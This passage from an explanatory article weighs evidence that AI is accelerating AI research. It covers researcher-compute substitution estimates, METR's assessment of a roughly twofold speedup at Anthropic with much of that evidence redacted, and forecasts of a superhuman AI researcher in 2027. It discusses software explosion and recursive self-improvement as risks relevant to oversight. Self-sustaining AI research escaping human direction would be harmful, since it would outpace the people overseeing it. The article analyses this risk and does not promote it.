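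Finally, Davidson finds a maximum speedup of less than ten times implausible. With unlimited brilliant researchers, he argues, a company could design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale, stop failures early and improve every part of its software. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low maximum.

He concluded that $\rho$ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case computing power would become a serious limit only in the later stages. He gave a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, which he defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without extra hardware.

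In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the manufacturing estimates with data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on researchers and computing power between 2014 and 2024. If companies readily switch from one input to the other when relative prices change, the two are good substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu used total computing power, they found that the two inputs substitute for each other well enough to remove the ceiling. When they instead measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could run, they found that researchers could hardly replace it.

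So the answer depends on whether researchers need such large experiments. Davidson points out that companies could run fewer and fewer of them over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. Epoch AI counters that some innovations work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them.

A separate 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives good evidence for Epoch AI's point. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power and accounted for most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023. Khatri and colleagues' small tests of RL methods could also mislead if a method's advantage depends on computing power. If a company has to test ideas at a tenth of the size of its largest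 run, ten tests use as much computing power as that run, no matter how many AI researchers it has.

Current data can't settle the dispute because, as the table also shows, the predicted pace is nearly the same for all three values of $\rho$ up to about ten times today's labour.

### Code, surveys and delegated tasks

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI helps their own researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from standard economic models that this implied at least a doubling of each researcher's output, if the code was as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagreed. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code means twice the output. But AI may write longer code, or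 code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

Asking the staff is easier, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) cited this kind of difficulty in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

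Controlled experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported that programmers in a follow-up study withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the benefit.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to increase by less than either of these, because research has other bottlenecks.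 People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

The later figure of 46% for tasks of two to four hours is consistent with this. An assistant that fails at about half of such tasks can save a lot of time if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but it can't yet run a research programme by itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on training, computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

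| Finding | How METR reached it |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Calculated from benchmark scores |
| The speedup is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same kind of calculation with other choices of method |
| The speedup is 1.4 times | Calculated with other companies' models included |
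| Capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before (1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising) | Judgement, from the scores and internal evidence |
| AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | A guess that METR calls substantially uncertain |

The baseline for these comparisons is March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times the baseline rate, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. A steady rise on such an index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a faster rise means the exponential growth rate increased.

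METR offered two explanations for why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Adding the internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders can't repeat this part of the analysis.

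The role of AI is much less certain than the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but it thought AI had probably contributed less than other causes in late 2025. A company could also speed up by hiring better researchers or discovering a better training method. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors.

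Anthropic was only slightly more cautious in August, when it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of its account was just under 2, that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. A factor of 2 matters because it is part of an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

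METR's assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up on tasks with clear answers, and moderate evidence that AI was the main reason. It doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. Giving researchers better tools speeds up their work even if $r$ is 0.5, just as hiring more people would. To detect a self-sustaining explosion, METR would have to see progress keep accelerating after AI was doing nearly all the research, and without help from new chips.

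### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches attributing 80% of a doubling in speed to AI on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. If the total speedup were 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation would give 1.3.

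A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. If better software normally accounts for 45% of progress (roughly its share in Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute) and AI speeds up only software, then software must improve about 2.5 times as fast. In the economists' model with $\rho = -0.2$, that takes about eight times as much research labour.

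All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Method | Predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher |
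|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speedup per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

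The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data, and a mistake there would move several dates at once. The forecasters also thought the staff estimates might be too optimistic. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Their main model had also failed to predict the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%. In response, the group kept only the simulated futures in which the speedup had happened. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it makes the February date depend heavily on one uncertain number. When the group also required the speedup in May 2026 to be only 1.2-fold, the predicted dates moved later.

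Earlier forecasts relied more on time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knew what horizon, if any, would let AI replace a company's programmers. They had begun to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programming.

The group's record suggests some caution about its dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to 75%. Other forecasters have predicted even slower progress. In February 2026, Kwa's simpler model predicted that AI would be doing 99% of AI research in about 2032.
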